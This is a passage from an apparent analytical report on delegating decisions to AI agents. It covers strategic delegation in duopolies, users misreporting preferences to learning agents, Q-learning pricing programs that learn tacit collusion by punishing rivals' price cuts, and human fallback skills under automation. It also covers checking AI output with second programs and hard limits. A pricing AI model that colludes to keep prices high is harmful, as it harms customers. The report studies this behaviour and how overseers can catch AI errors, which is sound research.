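A principal can also use an agent who has different incentives. Schelling gives the example of a car insurance company, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. In *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (2009), a reprint of a 1985 article, the economist John Vickers applies the idea to a firm that has a market to itself. If a competitor enters, the firm earns more by sharing the market than by starting a price war, so its threat to fight isn't credible. But if it has handed control to a manager who is known to fight regardless of profit, the competitor stays away.

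The option to override weakens all of these commitments. A seller who knows that the buyer can call her board for more money will wait for her to do it.

### Two firms that choose how much to produce

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who care only about profit but can pay their managers partly for sales revenue. Because revenue is measured before costs, a manager paid this way acts as though production were cheaper than it is. A firm could give a learned agent the same incentive by understating production costs in the agent's reward.

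Take two firms that make the same product and produce $q_1$ and $q_2$ units. The price minus the cost of making a unit is $30 - q_1 - q_2$. If firm 1 understates its unit cost to its agent by $k_1$, the agent maximises

$$q_1\,(30 + k_1 - q_1 - q_2)$$

and its best reply is to produce $(30 + k_1 - q_2)/2$. When both agents make their best replies, firm 1 produces $(30 + 2k_1 - k_2)/3$, and firm 2's output follows the same formula with the numbers swapped.

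| Instructions | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Price minus cost | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Only firm 1 understates its cost, by 7.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5 | 56.25 |
| Both understate their costs, by 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 72 | 72 |

Firm 1's agent produces more than would be profitable if firm 2 kept producing 10, which pushes the price down. Firm 2's agent responds by cutting production to 7.5, and firm 1's extra sales then more than make up for the lower price.

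But Firm 2 can do the same. When each firm chooses the best $k$ given the other's choice, both choose 6 and earn 72, less than if both had given honest instructions. A firm that went back to honest instructions while its rival kept to 6 would earn only 64, so neither gains by changing alone. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

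Firm 1's advantage in the second row also depends on not overriding its agent. With the rival producing 7.5, firm 1 would earn about 127 if it overrode its agent and produced 11.25 instead of 15. But a rival that expected this would not cut its production to 7.5, and both firms would again produce 10.

Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows how the other is paid. They argue that contracts rarely change, so managers would learn each other's incentives by competing repeatedly. They find that the incentive to distort instructions fades as the number of firms grows, and that a monopolist has none because it has no rival to influence. The theory is therefore about markets with a few large firms.

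### Two shops that choose their prices

Aggressive instructions are a mistake in many markets where firms compete on price. A firm that produces more leads its rival to produce less, but raising its price gives the rival room to do the same. Fershtman and Judd show that owners in these markets will want less aggressive managers.

The two online shops from the start of the report each sold $100 - 2p + r$ units at a price of $p$ when the rival charged $r$. When both give their agents honest instructions, each charges about 33.3 and earns 2,222 a day. Suppose one shop tells its agent to treat every unit as costing 4.5 more than it does. Its price rises to 35.7, and the other shop's agent responds by raising its price to 33.9. Daily profit rises to 2,232 for the first shop and 2,302 for the second, so the second gains about eight times as much without changing its instructions.

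If both shops choose their best instructions, each again overstates the cost by about 4.5, charges 36.4 and earns 2,314. Both shops gain because their customers pay higher prices. Sklivas (1987) reached the same general conclusion, that delegation makes firms behave more competitively when they choose quantities and more like a cartel when they choose prices.

A firm may not know which kind of competition it faces. An instruction to win market share could be profitable for a manufacturer that must set its output in advance but costly for a shop that can change its prices every hour.

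### Whether to tell a learning agent the truth

The user of a learned agent typically enters a few numbers, such as what a product costs or how much a click on an advertisement is worth to her. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) ask whether she should enter the true numbers.

In their model the agents play the same game over and over and minimise *regret*. This means that in the long run an agent's average result, judged by the numbers its user entered, is at least about as good as it would have been if the agent had always played any one action. Each user $i$ has true preferences $s_i$ and reports $p_i$, which may be different. Her own payoff over $T$ rounds is

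$$U_i(s_i, p_1, \dots, p_n) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(s_i, \mathbf{a}^t)$$

where $\mathbf{a}^t$ lists the actions that all the agents take in round $t$ and $u_i$ gives the value of those actions to user $i$. The agents act on the reports, but each user's payoff depends on her true preferences. The users are therefore playing a game of their own, in which a move is a report. Kolumbus and Nisan call this the meta-game, and they call it *manipulation-free* if truthful reporting is an equilibrium, so that no user can gain by lying when everyone else tells the truth.

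The duopoly is not manipulation-free. Kolumbus and Nisan analyse a version in which the firms report their unit costs to their agents. If both report honestly, each earns 1/36. A firm that alone understates its cost earns 1/32, but in equilibrium both understate and each earns 1/50. These are the earlier profits divided by 3,600. The agents no longer need to know each other's instructions, however, because each adapts to what the other produces.

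With two firms and this simple kind of demand and costs, truthful reporting is an equilibrium in only two cases. In the first, a firm would produce nothing if both reported truthfully, so there is no competition to influence. In the second, both firms have zero costs, so neither has anything to understate.

Lying can also be beneficial in games where the users' interests conflict much more directly. In the next example, one user's agent chooses a row and the other's chooses a column. Each cell gives the row user's payoff first.

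| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

Neither agent can settle on one action, because the other would exploit it. On average, each ends up mixing its actions in the proportions that leave the other with nothing to gain by switching. Let $c$ be the value the row user reports for top left, whose true value is 2. The column agent then plays left with the probability $q$ that makes top and bottom equally good according to that report:

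$$cq - (1-q) = -q + (1-q), \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{2}{c+3}$$

If the row user reports the truth, $q$ is 2/5 and she earns 1/5 per round. If she understates the value of her favourite outcome by reporting 1, her agent needs the other side to play left more often before top is worth playing, and $q$ rises to 1/2. Her agent still plays top two thirds of the time, so she now earns 1/3 per round.

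The column user can lie too. If both users report 1 for their largest payoff, they earn 1/4 and 1/2, more than they would with the truth, but each then has a reason to change her report. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, they earn 1/5 and 1/3, the same as if both had been honest. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that users earn their honest payoffs in the meta-game equilibrium of every two-by-two game of this type. They also show that such a game is manipulation-free only if its equilibrium stays the same when the players swap roles, as it does in ordinary matching pennies, where every payoff is 1 or −1.

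A user may gain by misreporting even when one action is best for her whatever the others do. She can gain whenever she would do better if she could commit to a different action and let the others respond. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, misreporting eventually leaves both users better off than honesty would.

A companion paper on auctions found that users have reason to lie to their agents in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves in these auctions do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. In first-price auctions, where people normally bid less than the item is worth to them, users do better to tell their agents the truth. A platform that chose a second-price auction to encourage truthful bidding can therefore lose that benefit when agents replace human bidders.

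A user has to know a good deal about her rivals' preferences and agents to calculate a profitable lie. A pricing manager who knows neither might do worse by lying than by entering her real cost. The results also describe the long run, and a market may change before the agents' average behaviour settles.

### How pricing algorithms can keep prices high

Regret-minimising agents don't try to punish a rival for cutting its price. Agents trained by other methods can learn to do so, and this can lead to what economists call tacit collusion, where prices stay high without any agreement between the firms.

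The method they have studied most is *Q-learning*. The program keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, one for each action $a$ in each state $s$. In a pricing game the state might be the prices both firms charged in the last round, and the action is the next price. After each round the program updates its table by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

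where $r$ is the profit it just made, $s'$ is the new state, $\gamma$ is the weight on future profit, and $\eta$ sets how far one round's result changes the estimate. Because the state includes the rival's last price, the program can learn to charge a high price after the rival has done so and a low one after the rival has undercut it. If its rival is also learning, it may find that undercutting brings one good round followed by bad ones.

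In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) trained a program like this by self-play in a simple market. Two firms with no costs each choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty customers buy from the cheaper firm as long as it charges no more than 4, and they split evenly if the prices are equal. The program learned to charge 4 if, in the last round, both firms had charged 4 or both had charged 1, and to charge 1 otherwise.

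Two firms that both charge 4 earn 120 each. A firm that undercuts this program by charging 3 earns 180, but in the next round the program charges 1, so the firm can earn at most 30. It makes 210 over the two rounds instead of 240. Undercutting is unprofitable as long as the firm values the next round's profit at least two thirds as much as this round's.

Simulations by Calvano and colleagues in 2020 and by Klein in 2021 had already shown that Q-learning programs could arrive at high prices by themselves. Den Boer and colleagues objected in 2022 that such programs learn too slowly for this to be likely in practice. Normann and colleagues agree that the programs learn too slowly in a live market, but a firm can train them in a simulator first.

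That answer raises the problem that DORA had in Diplomacy, where two separately trained versions did badly together. The problem is smaller if competing firms use the same program. According to the economist Joseph Harrington, firms often buy their pricing algorithms from a common supplier, and the US Department of Justice argued in a recent case that competing hotels had done so. But not all such programs learn. Normann and colleagues cite a survey in which 27% of companies that sell repricing software to online merchants said their algorithms were self-learning.

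The best field evidence cited here comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues found in 2024 that where two stations competed, margins were significantly higher if both used a pricing algorithm. If only one did, margins were about the same as under human pricing. Studies of rental housing and online retail have also linked algorithms to higher prices or closer coordination. Algorithms therefore probably raise some prices, but these findings don't establish that the programs learned to punish undercutting, because software that simply matches a rival's price cut within minutes could also discourage price cuts.

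### An experiment in which people chose whether to delegate

Simulations usually assume that every firm uses an algorithm. Normann and colleagues instead let people decide whether to use one, in a laboratory experiment with 300 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Participants played the pricing game in pairs for five series of rounds, with a new partner for each series. Each series had a 95% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted about 20 rounds on average.

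One group of 100 participants set all their own prices. A second group could delegate pricing to the trained program at the start of each series, and those who did had to leave it in charge until the series ended. In the third group, participants who adopted the program saw its price filled in each round and could accept or replace it. The program did not keep learning during the experiment. All participants practised against it beforehand, and the groups that could use it also saw how much it had earned in an earlier study.

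On average, 53% of participants adopted the program under full delegation, and 82% did when they could override it. Adoption ranged from 45% to 86% depending on the group and the series, and it fell over time in both groups. The table shows the average market price, which is the lower of the two firms' prices.

| Group | First series | Last series |
|---|---|---|
| No program available | 2.52 | 3.12 |
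| Program with full delegation | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Program with override | 2.09 | 2.22 |

Full delegation raised prices at first, as one would expect from a program that had learned to collude. By the last series, those prices had fallen, and prices were highest among people without a program, who had learned to cooperate with each other.

When both firms delegated fully, they charged 4 throughout and earned 120 each per round. But after the first series, both firms delegated fully in only about a quarter of the markets. In about half, only one firm delegated, and it earned an average of 57 a round while its rival earned 95.

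Many of the rivals had found a way to reduce the program's earnings. They undercut it by charging 3, charged 1 in the next round so that the program would return to 4, and then undercut it again. The person who had delegated earns 0 and 30 in alternate rounds, or 15 on average. The undercutter averages 105, which is less than the 120 available from charging 4 every round. Participants used this cycle in about 35% of the mixed markets, and only 27% of those who faced the program cooperated with it consistently.

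Participants had practised against the program and knew that cooperating paid more, so Normann and colleagues conclude that they wanted to outperform their opponents. But this spite cost them little. Giving up 15 a round for 20 rounds came to about €2, and only one of the five series counted towards a participant's pay. A manager who had to explain the lost profit to her employer might behave differently.

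The override caused a different problem, because it let participants start price wars and then prolong them. If one participant replaced a recommended price of 4 with a lower one, the program recommended 1 in the next round and returned to 4 only after both firms had charged 1. Participants replaced the recommended 1 with a higher price 32% to 43% of the time, probably to end the price war sooner, but that delayed the return to 4. When both firms had adopted the program with the override, they earned 69 a round, compared with 120 under full delegation.

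So being able to override the program made people more willing to use it but removed most of what made it profitable. Like Schelling's buyer, a participant who could change her mind could not make a firm commitment.

The petrol-station results are consistent with this experiment, since margins rose only when both competitors used algorithms. How often that happens in other markets will depend on which firms adopt them, which a laboratory experiment can't determine. A program trained partly against people might handle undercutting better. Normann and colleagues doubt that a harsher program would help, because people also undercut too often against programs that punish it permanently.

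### Delegation and cooperation

In the pricing game, two firms can cooperate at their customers' expense. Other experiments test whether delegation changes cooperation when no customer is involved. Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis compared people who decided for themselves, people who had to delegate to an AI, and people who could choose whether to delegate. Those who delegated controlled what the agent would do by writing its rules, setting its goal, choosing its training data or writing a prompt.

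RC Trust (2026), the researchers' own centre, reports the first results. Delegation increased generosity in the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another who has no say. It reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and two related games.

The payoffs in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), a separate experiment, show how two of these games differ. In its prisoner's dilemma, players get 5 each if both cooperate and 3 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets 1 and the other gets 8, so a player always gets more by refusing. In its stag hunt, players get 8 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does. A player who refuses while the other cooperates gets only 5, so she should cooperate if she expects the other to. The third game, the snowdrift game, is like two drivers stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each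 would rather the other dug, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck.

A player's choices in these three games depend partly on what she expects the other player to do, unlike in the dictator game, where the recipient can't respond. One possible explanation is therefore that delegation makes people think more strategically or trust each other less, without making them more selfish. The announcement gives no effect sizes and doesn't report how many of the planned 3,200 participants the first results cover. In a collective-risk game, by contrast, Fernández Domingos and colleagues found more cooperation among people who delegated, though the effect was weaker when people and agents played in the same group.

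In all four of Terrucha and Köbis's games, people were more likely to delegate again if delegation had earned them more money than deciding for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, this could make cooperation harder to sustain, because someone whose agent earns 8 by defecting against a cooperative partner has an incentive to delegate again.

### What is reasonable for one principal and what is good for everyone

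A firm usually judges an agent by whether the agent earns more than the people it replaces. If the firm's rivals haven't yet delegated, the result may not last. In the duopoly, the first firm to give its agent aggressive instructions would call the trial a success, but once its rival copied it, both would earn less than before. Each could still reasonably continue, because neither could gain by stopping alone.

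When both agents are aggressive, customers gain more than the firms lose. The price falls by 4 and customers buy 24 units instead of 20, so customers gain 88 and the firms lose 56 between them. In the pricing example, by contrast, the two shops' softer instructions bring them about 184 more a day in total and cost their customers about 395.

Delegation that is reasonable for a principal can therefore be good or bad for others. People who bargain for themselves may benefit from other people's delegates, as they seem to have done in Zhu and colleagues' trading game, but a shop's customers can lose even when both shops have chosen sensibly. In the pricing experiment, the power to override the program lowered the profits of the firms that used it, and their customers paid less.

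To escape the duopoly's trap, firms would have to agree to hold their agents back, but competition law exists to prevent agreements to produce less. A competition authority cannot assume that every market with pricing algorithms has high prices, since the option to use one eventually lowered prices in the experiment. It has better reason to look at markets where every firm has delegated, especially to the same supplier, because the petrol stations' margins rose and the laboratory program held its price at 4 only when both sides used an algorithm.

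## Whether people who delegate can still check the algorithm and take over

A manager's power to override a pricing program is useful only if she can recognise a bad price and set a better one. She keeps up that skill partly by correcting the program, and a better program gives her less to correct. If the program's error rate falls from one price in 20 to one in 1,000, the number of errors she can correct in every thousand prices falls from 50 to one, and that one will probably be an unusual case.

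*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) traces this difficulty to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". The paper gives programming as a current example. AI now writes about three quarters of new code at Google, and engineers approve it. When the AI is unavailable or gets something wrong, an engineer who may now spend more time reviewing code than writing it has to do the work unaided.

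### How much practice a fallback needs

Singh and colleagues model a firm that relies on a worker when its AI fails. The worker's skill $s$ is the share of tasks she completes correctly by herself, and the AI's capability $a$ is the share it completes correctly when it works. The AI fails with probability $f$, so its *reliability* is $1-f$. The firm chooses the worker's *engagement* $h$, which measures how much of the work goes through her while the AI is working, on a scale from 0 to 1.

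She is less capable than the AI, so engaging her lowers output today. The benefit comes later, through her skill, which changes from one period to the next by

$$(a-s)(1-f)\left[\phi f h - \mu(1-h)\right]$$

The first term in the square brackets represents learning, at a speed set by $\phi$, and the second represents erosion, at a speed set by $\mu$. For a given level of engagement, learning is proportional to $f(1-f)$, which is highest when the AI fails half the time. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn by working with good output and by having to manage alone. The worker gets no good output if the AI always fails, and no practice at managing alone if it never does. In the model, she learns about 25 times as fast with an AI that fails half the time as with one that fails 1% of the time.

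Her skill stays constant when

$$h = \frac{\mu}{\phi f + \mu}$$

With rates from Singh and colleagues' examples ($\phi = 0.5$ and $\mu = 0.3$), the required engagement is 55% if the AI fails half the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. The peak in learning depends on the assumption that people need both kinds of experience. But even if they learn only from the AI's failures, they need to engage more when the AI is more reliable.

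The firm may not want to pay for that much engagement. Suppose perfect output is worth 100, the AI's capability is 0.9, the worker's skill is 0.5 and the AI fails 20% of the time. Suppose also that full engagement moves output 5% of the way from the AI's level to the worker's. Full engagement then costs the firm 1.6 now and leaves the worker with a skill of 0.53 instead of 0.40. If the AI still fails 20% of the time in the next period, the extra skill is worth about 2.6, which is more than it cost. If the AI fails only 10% of the time, the extra skill is worth 1.3, which is less. A firm that expects its AI to improve may therefore stop investing in the worker's skill before the AI has improved.

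These figures exclude wages and count only the output the worker can't replace as the loss from a failure. If the loss from a badly handled failure were ten times as large, engaging her would be worthwhile as long as the AI failed more than about 1.25% of the time. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the AI has failed, which is more realistic for a program that stops working than for one that sets a plausible but wrong price.

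### Who pays for a skill that workers can take elsewhere

If the manager leaves, the firm loses her skill. In Singh and colleagues' model, firms pay the same market wage for a given level of skill, and workers choose between two firms again after the first period. Each firm then gets half of the later profit, regardless of which one built the skill. The basic argument, which the economist Gary Becker made in 1962, is that a firm in a competitive labour market has no reason to pay for training that is equally useful to other employers.

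But the chance to practise may attract workers to a firm, which gives the firm another reason to keep its workers engaged. That reason is strongest for workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, because engaging them reduces output less and extra skill adds more to their future wages. A firm whose workers can't leave would concentrate on the least skilled. Singh and colleagues find that when workers respond only weakly to the chance to build skill, competition leads firms to invest no more in skill than a firm whose workers can't leave, and usually less.

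In one of their examples, two identical firms end up behaving differently. One engages its workers fully and earns 7.47 per worker. The other doesn't engage its workers at all and earns 7.73, because it can later employ people the first firm trained. The example shows that free-riding can be profitable, but it is weak evidence about highly reliable systems because its AI fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later. A professional body could reduce free-riding by requiring every firm to give its workers practice working without AI.

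### Why a firm might prefer a less reliable AI

Even a manager who keeps her skill may make less effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that wants both a person and an AI to look for the best project. The person can raise her chance of success by working harder. If the AI has the final decision, her work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so an AI that succeeds more often gives her less reason to work.

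For example, suppose the AI's choice is worth 100 to the firm and hers is worth 80, because she has slightly different preferences. In a simple version of the model, her effort is $e = 1-q$, and the firm's average result is

$$100q + 80(1-q)^2$$

Without an AI, the firm gets 80. An AI that succeeds half the time lowers the average to 70, because the person now finds a good project only half the time too. The firm does better with an AI only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time. At 90%, the average is about 91.

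A firm could respond by giving the person the final decision. If she values the AI's choice at 80% of her own, her effort with the 50% AI rises from 0.5 to 0.6. But the firm's average falls to 68, because she now chooses her own favourite project even when the AI has found one the firm likes better. Athey and colleagues show that giving her authority is worthwhile when her aims are close enough to the firm's and her effort responds strongly enough. They also find that a firm may prefer an AI biased against the person's interests, because she will work harder to avoid its recommendations.

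Singh and colleagues cite Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's related result that paying people to stay vigilant can become too expensive as an AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a worker needs $3 to make each check worth her effort, and the firm pays her only for the mistakes she finds. If one item in 20 is wrong, the firm has to pay her $60 per mistake, but if one in 1,000 is wrong, it has to pay $3,000.

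Neither argument shows that firms should make a good AI worse. Athey and colleagues leave out incentive pay, and a firm might get the same effort by asking for the person's judgement before showing her the AI's. Their model also doesn't let skill fade with disuse, so the person can resume full effort whenever the firm needs it. If an AI is perfect, the firm should let it decide.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

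The best-known evidence on whether experienced workers lose skill comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date.

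Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But the study has no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The reason for the examination is unknown for 37% of the patients in the main comparison, which makes it hard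 to rule out a change in who was examined.

The colonoscopies with AI add to this doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than they had done before they had it. Either the doctors had become worse even with its help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, also stayed almost the same, at about six per 100 colonoscopies. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about blaming AI alone.

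If AI did cause the decline, three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without AI because they had become used to its help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused, but they didn't measure motivation or focus.

A Norwegian trial didn't find a lasting decline in how often doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped.

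| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors were no better or worse after using AI than before. They had gained an average of 17 months' experience by then, so they might have been expected to improve. Several of them also performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results are more precise but still compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI hadn't helped them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

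The Norwegian trial measured performance after the AI was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so it isn't a direct replication. Pedersen and colleagues note that the loss could be real but temporary. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline, although doctors may improve for other reasons over that time. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

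But routine use of AI doesn't always make people worse at working without it. Yao cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which call-centre workers still handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it.

### The loss of Air France Flight 447

A temporary loss of attention or skill can still be disastrous if someone has to take over immediately. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its speed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. A co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

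The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, found in its final 2012 report that the crew never recognised the stall. The co-pilots had no training in flying manually or dealing with unreliable speed readings at high altitude. The BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying and stall recovery.

The accident shows how a reliable system can hand control to people who are unprepared for the situation in which it fails. It is weaker evidence that automation destroys skill, because the co-pilots had never been trained for this situation. Confusing instruments and warnings also made the situation harder to understand. But the pilots could make ordinary flights without this training only because the autopilot normally flew the plane at that altitude.

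### When checking is easier than doing

One reply is that people can check a result without being able to produce it themselves. A club chess player may not be able to find a forced checkmate in five moves, but once an engine shows it to her, she can check it by going through the opponent's possible replies. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call this property of a task verifiability. Mathematical proofs and some computer code have it, because another program can check them mechanically. Open-ended research lacks it, so people have to do a lot of work to check the results.

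Pricing lies between the two. Anyone can see that a television is on sale below cost, and a simple rule can block such a price. But a price that slowly drives away regular customers may look sensible. To recognise the problem, the manager has to know how customers would have responded to a different price, which she would also need to know to set the price herself. A chess engine's quiet positional move is similarly hard to judge, because no short sequence of moves proves that it is good.

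An audit of past results needs less judgement, but it also takes time. If one price in 1,000 is wrong and the manager checks 50 a day, she will come across a wrong one about every 20 days, and she may not recognise it. She may also not find out whether her corrections help, because when she replaces a price, she can't see what the program's price would have earned. Singh and colleagues cite a model by de Véricourt and Gürkan in which this kind of missing information can prevent supervisors from ever learning whether the machine is better than they are. They also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of experiments, in which people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, so a manager who checks poorly can make the results worse than if nobody checked.

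A second program could do the checking. Suppose the pricing program makes a mistake in 2% of its decisions and the second program misses 10% of those mistakes. Then 0.2% of decisions would contain an uncaught mistake. But if both programs learned from sales records that don't mark holidays, the second might miss 80% of the mistakes, leaving uncaught mistakes in 1.6% of decisions.

Programs that look separate can share weaknesses. Stockfish's network learned from positions evaluated by Leela, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between engines with nothing in common. The method that beat KataGo also worked against other Go programs. When two programs disagree, someone has to decide which is right, unless there is a safe default such as keeping yesterday's price. A second program therefore works best for catching clear errors when doing nothing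 does little harm.

### Limits on what the program may do

A firm can also reduce the damage from mistakes that nobody catches by limiting how much a program may spend, how far it may change a price and which systems it can access. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls for actions that people can't undo, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or emailing someone outside the firm. They also stress that a person can supervise only so many agents before getting tired and making mistakes.

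A separate system should enforce the limits by blocking forbidden actions, because an instruction works only if the agent follows it. For instance, the shop's website could block any price change of more than 10% that the program submits.

### Which remedies keep a fallback ready

The most direct way to keep the manager's skill is to schedule regular practice in which she makes decisions without the program. In the earlier pricing example, she earned 50 per decision and the program earned 70 when it worked, so having her make 5% of the decisions costs the firm at most 1 per decision, averaged over all decisions. If a failure loses 300 and she would have earned 50 instead, each failure she catches saves 350. The practice pays for itself if it helps her catch one extra failure in every 350 decisions.

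If the program fails once in 1,000 decisions, even catching every failure wouldn't cover that cost. The firm would have to reserve fewer decisions or find a cheaper way for the manager to practice. Pilots use simulators, and the firm could similarly add deliberately wrong prices to the list she reviews and block them from reaching customers. She would then see as many mistakes as the firm chose, however reliable the program became. But the planted mistakes would have to resemble real ones, and the firm couldn't include kinds of failure that no one had thought of.

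Reserving some pricing decisions for the manager gives her real responsibility as well as practice. The firm should reserve some difficult products for her, because a manager who prices only the easiest ones won't be ready when the program fails. Letting her override any of the program's decisions is a weaker substitute. The option to override makes people more willing to adopt a program, but it doesn't guarantee that they ever decide anything themselves.

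The firm can check whether the practice is working by testing the manager with the program switched off. These tests measure how well she sets prices, but she might still miss a bad price on an ordinary day, so the firm also needs to record how many planted mistakes she catches when she isn't expecting them.

Singh and colleagues list other measures, such as requiring workers to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to AI, or to commit to a judgement before they consult it. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI. Singh and colleagues don't compare how well these measures work.

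Spending limits and reversible actions don't preserve skill, but they reduce how much of it the firm needs at short notice. If the manager can restore yesterday's prices with one click, she has time to work out what went wrong or ask somebody who knows. A doctor who misses an adenoma may not see the patient again for years, and the crew of Flight 447 had only minutes to respond. Doctors and pilots therefore need to keep practising even when the machine rarely fails.
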